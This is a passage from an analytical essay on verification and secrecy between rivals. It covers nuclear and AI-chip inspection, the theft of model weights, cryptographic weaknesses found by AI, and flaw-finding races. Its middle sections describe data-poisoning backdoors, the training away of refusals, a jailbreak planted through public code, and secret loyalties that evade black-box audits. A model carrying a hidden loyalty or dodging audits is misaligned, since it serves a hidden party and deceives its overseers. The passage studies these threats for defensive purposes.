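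Marleau later helped develop CONFIDANTE, a method that needs no preload. R&D World's *Overcoming the Trust Barrier in Nuclear Weapons Verification Measurements* (2017) describes a single detector inside a rotating cylinder with a pattern of openings. The pattern on one half is the inverse of that on the other, so the signals from identical objects on opposite sides cancel out and the detector's count stays steady. The inspector could run the measurement in person. The method matched two identical pieces of plutonium dioxide at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory and also showed that two different objects did not match. It still needs a trusted reference and careful alignment.

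All these instruments have so far been demonstrated only in the laboratory. Kowitt and colleagues write that no state has yet tried, under an arms control agreement, to prove to another that it has dismantled its nuclear weapons.

### AI chips in the host's own building

An agreement on AI would raise the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose two states promise to run certain safety tests on their most powerful models before deploying them widely. Each would have to show what thousands of chips had been doing for months, without revealing its models, data or code. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the task in two. Inspectors have to confirm that the chips did the work the state declares, and that the state is not doing undeclared work in either known or hidden data centres.

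Part of the inspection is bookkeeping. Suppose a data centre with 10,000 chips declares 240,000 chip-days of work in a 30-day month. If power meters suggested that the chips were busy for 290,000 chip-days, the inspectors would ask about the other 50,000. They could also repeat small parts of the declared work on computers that both sides trust and check that the results match.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes checking an AI chip's work with an extra processor, housed with the chip in a tamper-resistant case. This processor, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would let the chip's owner prove what the chip had done, for example that it had not exceeded an agreed amount of training. Some versions would also block forbidden work, which raises the same fears as a kill switch.

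A state would have to trust that its rival had not put a backdoor in the extra processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could design it together and justify every choice to each other. If they cannot cooperate that closely, each bloc could make its own processor, and the device would lock whenever the two disagreed. A backdoor in one processor would then be useless without a matching one in the other. But either bloc could stop the other's chips by making its own processor disagree, so this design is better at preventing unauthorized use than at ensuring that authorized use always works. They also suggest that each bloc make the cases that protect the other's chips, since it would want those cases to be hard to open.

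Aarne and Petrie would also have inspectors test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. This would probably expose a saboteur who had compromised thousands of devices, but it would almost certainly miss a single compromised device, and they note that one may be enough to steal a powerful model. They therefore want to distribute devices to customers at random, so that a saboteur cannot predict where a compromised one will go.

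Random distribution does not stop the customer from altering a device after delivery. A warhead inspection may last a few hours with the inspector in the room, but an AI chip may run for years in a building that the host owns and guards, where the host has plenty of time to tamper with it unobserved. In 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and a security company extracted a key that an Intel processor uses to certify the software it runs. The equipment they attached to the server's memory cost less than $1,000, far less than a state could spend.

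Any one safeguard might fail, so Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect a violation on its own.

| Layer | What it would check | What a state that owns the building could try |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip's own record of its work | Open the chip and extract its keys |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Send data by another route |
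| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the declared work explains the activity | Falsify readings or declare fake work |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know | Tell very few people and threaten them |
| Interviews | Whether employees' accounts agree | Choose and coach the employees |
| National intelligence | Whatever spies and intercepts can find | Hide the work from outsiders |

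If each layer had a 50% chance of catching a violation and worked independently, a cheat would escape all six once in 64 attempts. Some layers share a weakness, though Baker and colleagues call them "largely independent". The network taps and the sensors would both rely on trusted computers to analyse their data, so a host that corrupted those computers could defeat both. A small, loyal team could defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews. If the two layers in each pair always failed together, there would in effect be four layers, and the cheat would escape once in 16 attempts.

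Many AI chips can already block unapproved software from starting and protect data while processing it, but their makers designed these features for commercial customers, not for inspections between hostile states. Baker and colleagues found in July 2025 that engineers had yet to build or seriously test many of the other technologies. Baker and colleagues also expected that states could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until research made substantial progress. In 2026 the Center for Humane Technology, an American campaign group, was still urging governments to have the technology built. Interviews and whistleblower programmes could start sooner because they need no new equipment.

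Researchers at Uppsala University (2026) studied past arms control to learn how to combine such methods. They found that international bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other directly. They suggest that inspectors of AI should also rely mainly on continuous monitoring of computing, with visits as a backup. That seems sensible if states create an international body to do the monitoring. The suggestion has less support for an agreement in which the United States and China inspect each other, because states that inspect each other have seldom relied on remote monitoring.

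## Stolen AI models and AI models with hidden loyalties

Inspectors can count AI chips and seal them in cases, but the model that runs on the chips is only a file. It consists of weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a memory card.

Someone who copies a model's weights has the model itself and needs only chips to run it, whereas someone who steals the code for a nuclear bomb still has to reach the bomb before the owner changes the code. A developer can re-encrypt its own files with new keys, but that doesn't disable a readable copy that has already been stolen. Microsoft could watch its servers for forged passes, but a developer can't monitor a stolen model this way because the thief runs it on other machines.

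A thief who runs a stolen model also avoids most of the developer's safeguards. A developer can suspend customers who misuse its model and filter what they send, but only when the model runs on its own servers. Developers also train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can train a model to stop refusing.

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers. Within about a week somebody had posted them publicly. Meta asked websites to remove them but could not retrieve the copies that people had already downloaded. The KGB needed a new key list for each new month of messages, whereas a stolen model keeps the abilities it had on the day of the theft, though it falls behind as developers release better ones.

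Because model weights are large files, one defence against theft is to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. A terabyte takes a little over two hours to send at a gigabit per second but about three months at a megabit per second, which gives the owner far longer to notice. Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing data in 2025, though these don't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive.

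### How well developers guard their weights

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, set out the usual scale for rating how well a developer protects model weights from theft in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level describes the strongest attacker that the developer could probably stop. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, says that the report identifies 38 distinct methods of attack.

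| Level | Attacker the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a modest, opportunistic attempt |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state hackers on a routine operation |
| 5 | The most capable states, when the theft is a top priority |

In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes this to two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully" at level 3.

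The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which had little reason to exaggerate its own weakness. According to Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), the company admitted in its August risk report that its security was not enough against sophisticated insiders or government hackers using advanced techniques.

Rosen told the newspaper that the companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and give fewer employees access to sensitive information. These measures would slow their research, so a developer that guards its weights thoroughly may fall behind one that does not. Engineers have only begun to work out what the highest level of security would require. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to set rules for an AI data centre that could resist a top-priority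 operation by a leading state.

As far as the public record shows, no break-in at a leading developer has reached the model weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) lists two break-ins. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and learned about its technology. In April 2026 a group of outsiders used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model on the day it launched. This let them use the model but did not give them a copy of it.

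In September 2026 three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. Rao (2026) notes in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* that they were taking part in a bug-hunting programme, so this was a test rather than a theft. A state could presumably assign more people. No theft by a state has been confirmed, but this is only mildly reassuring, because copying weights, like photographing a key list, leaves the original in place and may go unnoticed.

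A rival can also obtain much of a model's ability without stealing its weights. In distillation, the rival sends the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale to models from four American developers, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The rival gets an imitation rather than the model itself, and the developer has some chance of spotting the questions because they pass through its servers.

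Research methods are even harder to guard than model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) observes that they are spread across code, documents and people's heads rather than stored in one file like weights, and an employee can pass some of them on in a short conversation.

### Sabotage, backdoors and secret loyalties

A rival who can reach a model before its owner uses it may prefer to change it rather than steal it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. A subverted model might have a general political slant, a backdoor that a trigger phrase activates, or a secret loyalty. A model with a fully developed secret loyalty would need no trigger, because it would work out for itself how to help the hidden party in each new situation and how to avoid detection.

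| Change to the model | How far it has got | Would ordinary tests find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | Technically feasible | Probably, because scores would fall |
| Political slant | Technically feasible | Probably, because it appears in answer after answer |
| Backdoor with a trigger | Demonstrated | Probably not |
| Secret loyalty limited to certain situations | Demonstrated in fairly small models | Probably not |
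| Secret loyalty that plans and adapts | Forecast | Unknown |

Banerjee and Aarne thought the models of the time lacked the intelligence, independence and awareness of their own situation needed for the last of these, but might soon acquire them. Models have improved since, so those limitations are less reassuring now.

An outsider may also have planted a backdoor in an AI model. In 2025 a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and users could then get around the model's safety rules. This account comes from Pliny and a co-author, but it suggests that one person with no access to the company could influence its product.

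A model could be secretly loyal to a foreign state or to a senior executive of the company that developed it. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers, but they also worry about executives, who can often override security rules and give a business reason for unusual access. A government that buys a model might therefore have to worry about its supplier's chief executive as well as outsiders who attack the supplier.

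### How 250 documents planted a backdoor

Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text from the public web, where anybody can post. Researchers had usually assumed that a saboteur would need to control a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1 per cent, which for the largest models would be more than a saboteur could plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). The larger models were trained on proportionally more text.

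The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text to create a harmless backdoor. It was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 in models of every size, even though the largest had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on 260 billion tokens, so 0.1 per cent of its training data would have been 260 million tokens, about 600 times as many as the saboteur needed.

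The result may not apply to the models that governments would use. Leading models have far more than 13 billion parameters. Developers also train a model further after this stage to make it helpful and safe, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive that training. In a related experiment, a backdoor that switched the model from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean text. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2024 that some backdoors survive safety training, but they had planted theirs at a later stage.

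Producing gibberish is also one of the simplest kinds of misbehaviour. In a later experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model, it took about 900 examples to make the model respond to a fixed phrase with a fixed sentence, but about 60,000 to instil a loyalty that depended on the situation. So a lone saboteur might manage to plant a crude backdoor by posting text online, but probably not a subtle one.

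### Why nobody can read a model like a program

An owner cannot check a model the way it would check a program, because a model has no source code to read or recompile. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that no engineer chose, and nobody can identify the ones that make it refuse a request or recognize a tank.

An AI model's closest equivalent to source code is its training data and the program that trained it. But repeating a large training run seldom produces the same file, even if nobody has interfered, because thousands of chips finish their calculations in slightly different orders, which causes small differences that grow. Repeating the run could also cost as much as the original.

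A valid digital signature shows that a model's weights are the ones the developer approved, but they may have been compromised before approval, as the SolarWinds update was.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that in some cases even unlimited access to a model would not reveal a backdoor. They imagine a bank that pays a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The company secretly wants to be able to sell approvals.

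The company can use a digital signature to build the backdoor into any kind of classifier the bank orders. The altered classifier checks whether certain trivial details of an application, such as the last digits of the amount, form a valid signature. If they do, it gives the answer the company wants. However many applications the bank tests, it will practically never hit on a valid signature, for the same reason that a spy who has only the public key cannot forge an order. Seeing a few doctored applications would not help the bank make another. The signature protects the backdoor only from tests that look at the classifier's inputs and outputs, and a bank that examined the classifier's internal workings might find the part that checks signatures.

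For two simple kinds of model, Goldwasser and colleagues showed how a company could hide the backdoor even from a bank that can examine every weight and all the training data. The company uses the agreed training method and data but rigs the random numbers that the training starts from. These numbers look random to everyone else, much as the altered constant in Juniper's firewalls looked like any other.

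The proof assumes that no efficient method can solve certain mathematical problems. If somebody found one, the backdoor might become detectable. The proof also covers only a technique called random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer, while a modern language model has dozens of layers. For language models, it is therefore a warning that a clean result from a thorough inspection cannot be conclusive in general.

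In both constructions the saboteur controls the training. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that an outsider who can only add poisoned examples to the training data is in a weaker position. Every backdoor contains a rule for deciding what counts as a trigger. If the model can learn that rule from the saboteur's examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training, so the saboteur cannot plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

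Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Both the attacker and the defender succeeded when the secret rule was easy, and neither did better than chance when it was cryptographically hard. However, the defender needs examples of the trigger. An owner who does not suspect a backdoor has none, and may get the first ones only from an attack.

### What audits have found

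*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports the most direct test so far of audits for secret loyalties. Lamerton and Roger trained three versions of Qwen, an open Chinese model, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. When a user held extreme views that would benefit a particular politician, the altered models encouraged the user to act on them. This happened in about 70 per cent of the test conversations designed to trigger it, but in at most 2.5 per cent of similar conversations without that condition and 1 per cent of those about a different politician.

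Lamerton and Roger then questioned the models in five ways, 30 times each, as an auditor without access to the weights or training data might. They varied how much the auditor knew.

| What the auditor knew | Highest detection rate for any method and model |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden aims | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The situation that activates this one | 0% |
| The politician it favours | 17% |

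The 17 per cent is five answers out of 30, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. An automated auditor that held conversations with the models did no better. When it knew both the politician and the situation, it drew out the behaviour in 40 to 50 per cent of its conversations. But the smallest model had given similar answers 70 per cent of the time before anyone altered it, so even then the auditor could not always tell loyalty from ordinary bad behaviour.

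An auditor could list possible beneficiaries and situations and test the model on each pair. With 100 beneficiaries, 100 situations and 20 conversations for each pair, that would take 200,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider this kind of search too expensive to do by brute force. A government could probably afford it, but the search would miss the loyalty if the right pair were not on the list.

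Auditors are better at finding a model's hidden aims when they can examine more than its answers. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it within three days. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. The study tested only one model with one hidden aim, but its result fits Lamerton and Roger's. A government that rents a model from a company without seeing its weights or training data has the kind of access that has worked worst.

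Checking the training data also looked more promising in Lamerton and Roger's experiment. They had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate random samples of 100 training conversations for anything worrying. When 12.5 per cent of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned. When about 3 per cent was poisoned, one of the three with the top rating was.

That is useful if a rival has poisoned a large share of a small dataset, but it would not have caught the 250 documents. They made up about 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text, so a sample of 100 would include one of them only about once in 6,000 attempts, assuming documents of equal length. To find them, the owner would have to check every document. Haiku gave its top rating to two innocent conversations in each sample of 100. At that rate, checking 100 million documents would produce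 two million false alarms.

A saboteur can also disguise the poisoned data. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a model checking the data failed to filter out the poisoned examples even when it had a full description of the attack.

### Records, insiders and second opinions

Because detection is so unreliable, it is important to keep saboteurs away from training. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to record where each piece of data came from and every change anyone makes to it, in storage that nobody can alter undetected. If a website later turns out to have carried poisoned text, the developer can find out which models were trained on it. But a record of origin does not show that the text is harmless, because a saboteur can be a genuine member of a project, as the contributor who hid the XZ backdoor was.

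The more dangerous attacks usually require an insider, because the data for the later stages of training is mostly private and only someone who controls the training can rig its random numbers. To limit what insiders can do, Banerjee and Aarne propose that at least two people approve every change to a dataset and every release of a model. Developers would also sign the weights at each stage, so that nobody could swap in a poisoned version unnoticed. Like the Navy's two-person rule after Walker, these measures fail if two people conspire, and they are even weaker against an executive who can waive them.

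To keep a developer from rigging the random numbers used in training, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply them, or that several organizations generate them together so that they are random as long as one participant is honest. The developer would then have to prove that it had used those numbers and followed the agreed method. Such proofs take much more computation than the training itself, so they are not yet practical for a large model.

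An owner could also buy models from several developers and have them check each other's work, which Banerjee and Aarne mention briefly. If each of two models had a 10 per cent chance of containing a rival's backdoor, and the chances were independent, there would be a 1 per cent chance that both contained one. In practice the chances would not be independent, because developers train on much of the same public text and some train on the output of each other's models.

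Disagreements between models are also hard to interpret. In David Wheeler's test, clean compilers produced identical files, but two language models often give different answers even when neither has a hidden loyalty. A second model is therefore most useful for questions with a definite answer, such as whether a piece of code has a flaw, and much less useful for judging whether an intelligence briefing is slanted.

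### What a military can know about its model

An air force might use a model to identify targets for its drones. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a backdoored drone that works normally until it detects a particular marking, then fails to attack.

The air force can confidently check that the weights in each drone match the ones it approved, and field trials would show whether the model is generally poor at its job. But it cannot rule out that a marking the trials never included would trigger different behavior. If it has the weights and the training data, it can look for signs of such a trigger, but it should treat a clean result as only modest evidence that there is none.

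It also cannot know whether a rival has a copy, and a rival with a copy may not need a backdoor. The rival could test camouflage on the stolen model thousands of times until it found a pattern that the model mistook for a tree, then use that pattern to hide from the drones. A model inside a drone is especially exposed to theft because an enemy can recover the wreckage. Designers could encrypt the weights and have the drone erase the key if somebody opens it, much as later PALs disable a weapon after tampering.

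For a stolen model, the closest thing to changing a code would be training a replacement on different data. That takes far longer, and images that fool one model often fool another.

The air force can limit the damage if the model fails. Banerjee and Aarne recommend restricting a doubtful model to narrow tasks, isolating it from other systems and monitoring it, an approach called AI control. For the drone, this might mean adding a separate sensor based on a different physical principle and having a person approve each attack. These checks make a wrongful attack less likely, but they do little about the marking in Banerjee and Aarne's example, because the person has nothing to approve when the drone reports no target. The separate sensor would help only if it could report a target the model missed.

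## Whether secrets can be kept between equally capable rivals

In *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland argued that new technology could destroy the confidence on which nuclear deterrence depends. He imagined two roughly equal rivals rapidly inventing weapons. Neither would have tested its newest weapons in war or seen the other's, and some would exist only as designs that a factory could quickly build. Each side might also slip tiny spying and sabotage devices into the other's territory. Neither could then be sure that it could retaliate, and a state that found such devices would struggle to tell spying from the start of a war.

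Part of this was Gubrud's forecast that within the first few decades of this century, factories might build weapons atom by atom, using machines that could copy themselves in as little as fifteen minutes. A state that started three hours after its rival would be twelve doublings behind, outnumbered about 4,000 to one, until both ran short of materials. Nobody has built such machines so far. Kosal notes in *Military Applications of Nanotechnology* that the idea that nanotechnology will produce a new class of weapons "remains to be realized".

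The rest of the argument doesn't depend on these machines. If rivals' arsenals change quickly, stay hidden and can infiltrate each other, each side will be less sure how a war would go. Gubrud thought that information technology alone might have much the same effect. This seems right, and it fits the game theory of hidden attacks on nuclear controls.

He did not claim that equally capable rivals cannot keep any secrets from each other, though readers could easily take him to mean this. In his example of insect-sized devices quietly disabling a nuclear arsenal, the victim has fallen behind technologically. When he discussed equals, he worried most about surprise attacks at sea and in space, where their forces would be mixed together, and he assumed that the attacker could probably encrypt the order to attack securely. He was right to allow for this, because some secrets are much easier than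 others to keep from an equal.

### Why faster computers help the defender

A cipher with a *k*-bit key has 2^*k* possible keys, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. A rival that could try a billion billion keys a second would need about 18 seconds to try every 64-bit key, but about 11 trillion years to try every 128-bit key. Lengthening the key adds much less to the owner's work. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used shared-key cipher, scrambles each block of data 10 times with a 128-bit key and 14 times with a 256-bit key, so doubling the key's length adds about 40 per cent to the work of encrypting.

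If both sides' computers become a thousand times faster, the rival can search for keys about ten bits longer, but the owner can add ten bits to the key and still encrypt faster than before. As far as anyone knows, even a large quantum computer would only halve the effective length of a shared key, so a 256-bit key would still take about 2^128 steps to find.

This advantage disappears if the rival finds a shortcut, and nobody has proved that any practical cipher lacks one. RSA, the oldest widely used public-key method, relies on the difficulty of factoring, which here means splitting a large number into the two primes that produce it. Mathematicians already know shortcuts for this, so RSA keys have to be long. NIST, the US standards agency, rates a 1024-bit RSA key as about as hard to break as an 80-bit shared key, and a 3072-bit RSA key as about as hard as a 128-bit shared key. People trust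 RSA because mathematicians have studied factoring for about 350 years without finding a method fast enough to break long keys.

A state that finds a shortcut can keep it secret, but only until somebody else finds it too. Two secrets in cryptography ended this way, without any help from spies. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, secretly worked out the essentials of RSA, and three academics in the United States reinvented it four years later. By 1974 IBM's cipher designers knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack shared-key ciphers, and kept quiet at the NSA's request. The method stayed secret until two Israeli academics published it in 1990.

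### A cipher that needs no assumptions

A one-time pad is secure no matter how good the rival's mathematics is. The sender shifts each letter by a separate random amount, taken from a list that only the sender and receiver have, and both destroy the list after using it once.

Suppose the capital sends HOLD and the next four numbers on the pad are 5, 17, 2 and 20. H moves five places along the alphabet to M, and the other letters become F, N and X. A rival who intercepts MFNX cannot rule out any four-letter message. If the numbers had been 7, 23, 22 and 19, for example, MFNX would mean FIRE. Every set of four numbers is equally likely, so a faster computer would not help the rival work out which message was sent.

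Shannon proved that perfect secrecy requires a pad as long as all the messages it will ever protect. During the Second World War, Soviet officials issued some pages twice so that they could produce fewer, and American codebreakers eventually read all or part of about 3,000 messages as a result. A spy can also photograph a pad, as John Walker photographed key lists.

A one-time pad also doesn't prove who sent a message. A rival who guesses that MFNX means HOLD can change it to KZTY on the way, and the officer will decipher it as FIRE. To prevent this, the capital has to add an authentication tag. Mathematicians have designed tags that a rival cannot reliably forge even with unlimited computing power, as long as the capital uses a fresh key for each one.

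These methods are too cumbersome for most internet traffic, but orders to use nuclear weapons are short and rare, so a state could use one-time keys for them. A coded lock that allows only a few tries doesn't depend on mathematical problems being hard to solve either, because the rival has to test its guesses on the lock itself.

### What AI found in 2026

In October 2026 AI models disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known assumption about how hard some problems are. It concerned 3-SAT, the puzzle of setting *n* switches to meet a list of conditions. Each condition names three switches and requires at least one of them to be in a particular position. Trying every combination takes 2^*n* steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps, for some fixed *c* above zero.

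The computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes OpenAI's refutation in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). OpenAI's method takes roughly 2^(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*) steps, ignoring a constant in the exponent, so the exponent grows slightly more slowly than *n*. An internal Claude model also found a refutation, which Anthropic published in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

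This does not make any cipher in use easier to break. A rival can turn the search for a key into a 3-SAT puzzle, but the puzzle needs thousands of extra switches to represent the cipher's intermediate steps. If it has 10,000 switches in total, the constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the new method takes about 2^10,200 steps, whereas trying every 256-bit key takes 2^256. The constant would have to be about 40 times smaller for the method to be useful here.

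The refutation also leaves open P versus NP, the larger question of whether every puzzle whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. But it weakens one reason for trusting ciphers. Experts had relied on the hypothesis for 27 years because nobody could refute it, and people trust most ciphers for the same kind of reason.

In November Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in RSA with 1024-bit keys, according to the news site Digg. One lets attackers bypass older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring such keys in bulk. NIST had told American agencies to stop making signatures with 1024-bit keys by the end of 2013, so the weaknesses matter mainly for old equipment, but armed forces have a lot of it.

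On 30 November Anthropic published an attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the main post-quantum standards, which NIST chose to withstand quantum computers. The attack is not practical. Steven Bellovin, the historian of nuclear locks, jokes in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that the attack would take a quantum computer "noticeably larger than the size of the universe". Still, Anthropic said it was somewhat less confident in the standards' long-term security, which is awkward because everybody is now supposed to adopt them.

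Two days later the NSA urged the owners of national security systems to adopt post-quantum methods immediately. It said AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, linked this warning to the papers of 30 November. Anthropic and OpenAI then said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that the two were unrelated. Researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some internet cryptography while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public.

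### Which ciphers are weaker

The companies have not said which methods are affected. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, tried to infer them from the NSA's wording. The agency told operators to record where they used various public-key methods, including elliptic curves other than two large ones. The list left out RSA, which does much the same jobs as elliptic-curve methods but with longer keys. The NSA also accepted RSA and the larger curve P-384 as temporary alternatives. Valsorda concluded that the common 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought".

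Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, drew less confident conclusions from the same list. Both alternatives were already in the NSA's 2025 guidance, which set a minimum key length of 3072 bits for RSA. The new advisory would therefore probably have included them even if nobody had discovered anything.

Hurst's objection is good, but there is another reason to suspect elliptic curves. Moving to post-quantum methods would help only if the weakness were in public-key cryptography, where RSA and elliptic curves are the most widely used methods. According to Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026), the Financial Times reported that the findings did not compromise RSA with 2048-bit keys. That makes elliptic curves the most likely candidate, although the report relied on two unnamed people.

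Calling encryption "broken" may be too strong. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. British officials confirmed an undisclosed discovery and said there was "no immediate threat" (Tsai, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, 2026).

None of these announcements names AES or any other shared-key cipher. A military network that uses shared keys delivered by hand is therefore at less risk than one that sets up its keys with elliptic curves. Equipment that checks digital signatures may be more exposed, especially if nobody can replace its built-in public key. A rival who worked out the matching private key could sign a false order or a malicious update.

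### Secrets that have to last

A new cipher does not protect messages that a rival has already recorded. Suppose a secret must be kept for *x* years and its owner needs *y* years to replace the old cipher. The last messages sent with the old cipher are safe only if nobody breaks it for *x* + *y* years. Bellovin notes that the NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more. If it took four years to change ciphers, the old ones would have to remain unbroken for at least 79 years.

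Authentication does not have to last nearly as long as secrecy, because an order forged with old keys and methods is useless once receivers have changed them. A state can therefore be much more confident about authenticating its orders than about keeping its archives secret from an equally capable rival.

Organizations have nonetheless brought their plans forward. A 2026 executive order moved the US government's deadline for post-quantum cryptography from 2035 to 2030, and Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to convert their systems in the first half of 2027.

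### The dispute over slowing research

The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. VandeHei also reported that the Trump administration had asked for a pause, but could not establish whether every company had complied. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. The NSA disputed the reports on 8 December, according to Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026).

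The Information reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had already told researchers in mid-November to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions could break cryptography. In their joint statement, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods, but they did not announce a pause.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, whose work on undetectable backdoors was discussed earlier, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that ciphers become trusted by surviving attempts to break them, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. If American researchers stop, rivals may find the same weaknesses while defenders remain unaware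 of them. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the subject because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but this does not weaken her argument.

Two companies separately found weaknesses within months, which supports Goldwasser's argument about rediscovery, since another group with similar models could probably find them too. Her argument is less convincing about theft. A rival that is a year behind could get the answer immediately by stealing it from a company that cannot keep out a capable state. The reported plan for a small team would reduce that risk without ending the research, and is fairly close to the coordination with government that she welcomes.

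One worry about such a team is that the NSA has a reason to want new attacks for itself, since it reads foreign communications as well as protecting American ones. But in this case it told everyone to upgrade, which would make any such attack less useful.

### The race to find software flaws

A flaw in a program is harder to keep secret than a random key, because a rival can find it by examining the program. Unlike a mathematical weakness, though, it disappears once the owner fixes it.

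Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), argued that when attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding flaws, this helps attackers at first and defenders later. When both sides search only a little, they seldom find the same flaws, so most of the attacker's discoveries are still usable. The defender has already found and fixed most of what the attacker finds once both search thoroughly.

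In a simplified version of their model, a program has 100 flaws and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability *p*. On average, the attacker will know of 100*p*(1 − *p*) flaws that the defender has missed.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Average number known only to the attacker |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

An attacker may need only one flaw. Even in the last row, there is a 63 per cent chance that the attacker has at least one that the defender has missed.

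The table also holds only if defenders fix every flaw they find before anyone can use it. If they fix only a fraction *f* in time, the attacker has 100*p*(1 − *fp*) usable flaws. When *f* is one half or less, that number keeps rising until both sides have found everything, so more searching never begins to favour the defender, which makes fast repair as important as good detection.

In April 2026 Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start through Project Glasswing, which gave only selected organizations access to its Mythos Preview model so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Two months later Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed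 some requests to a weaker model.

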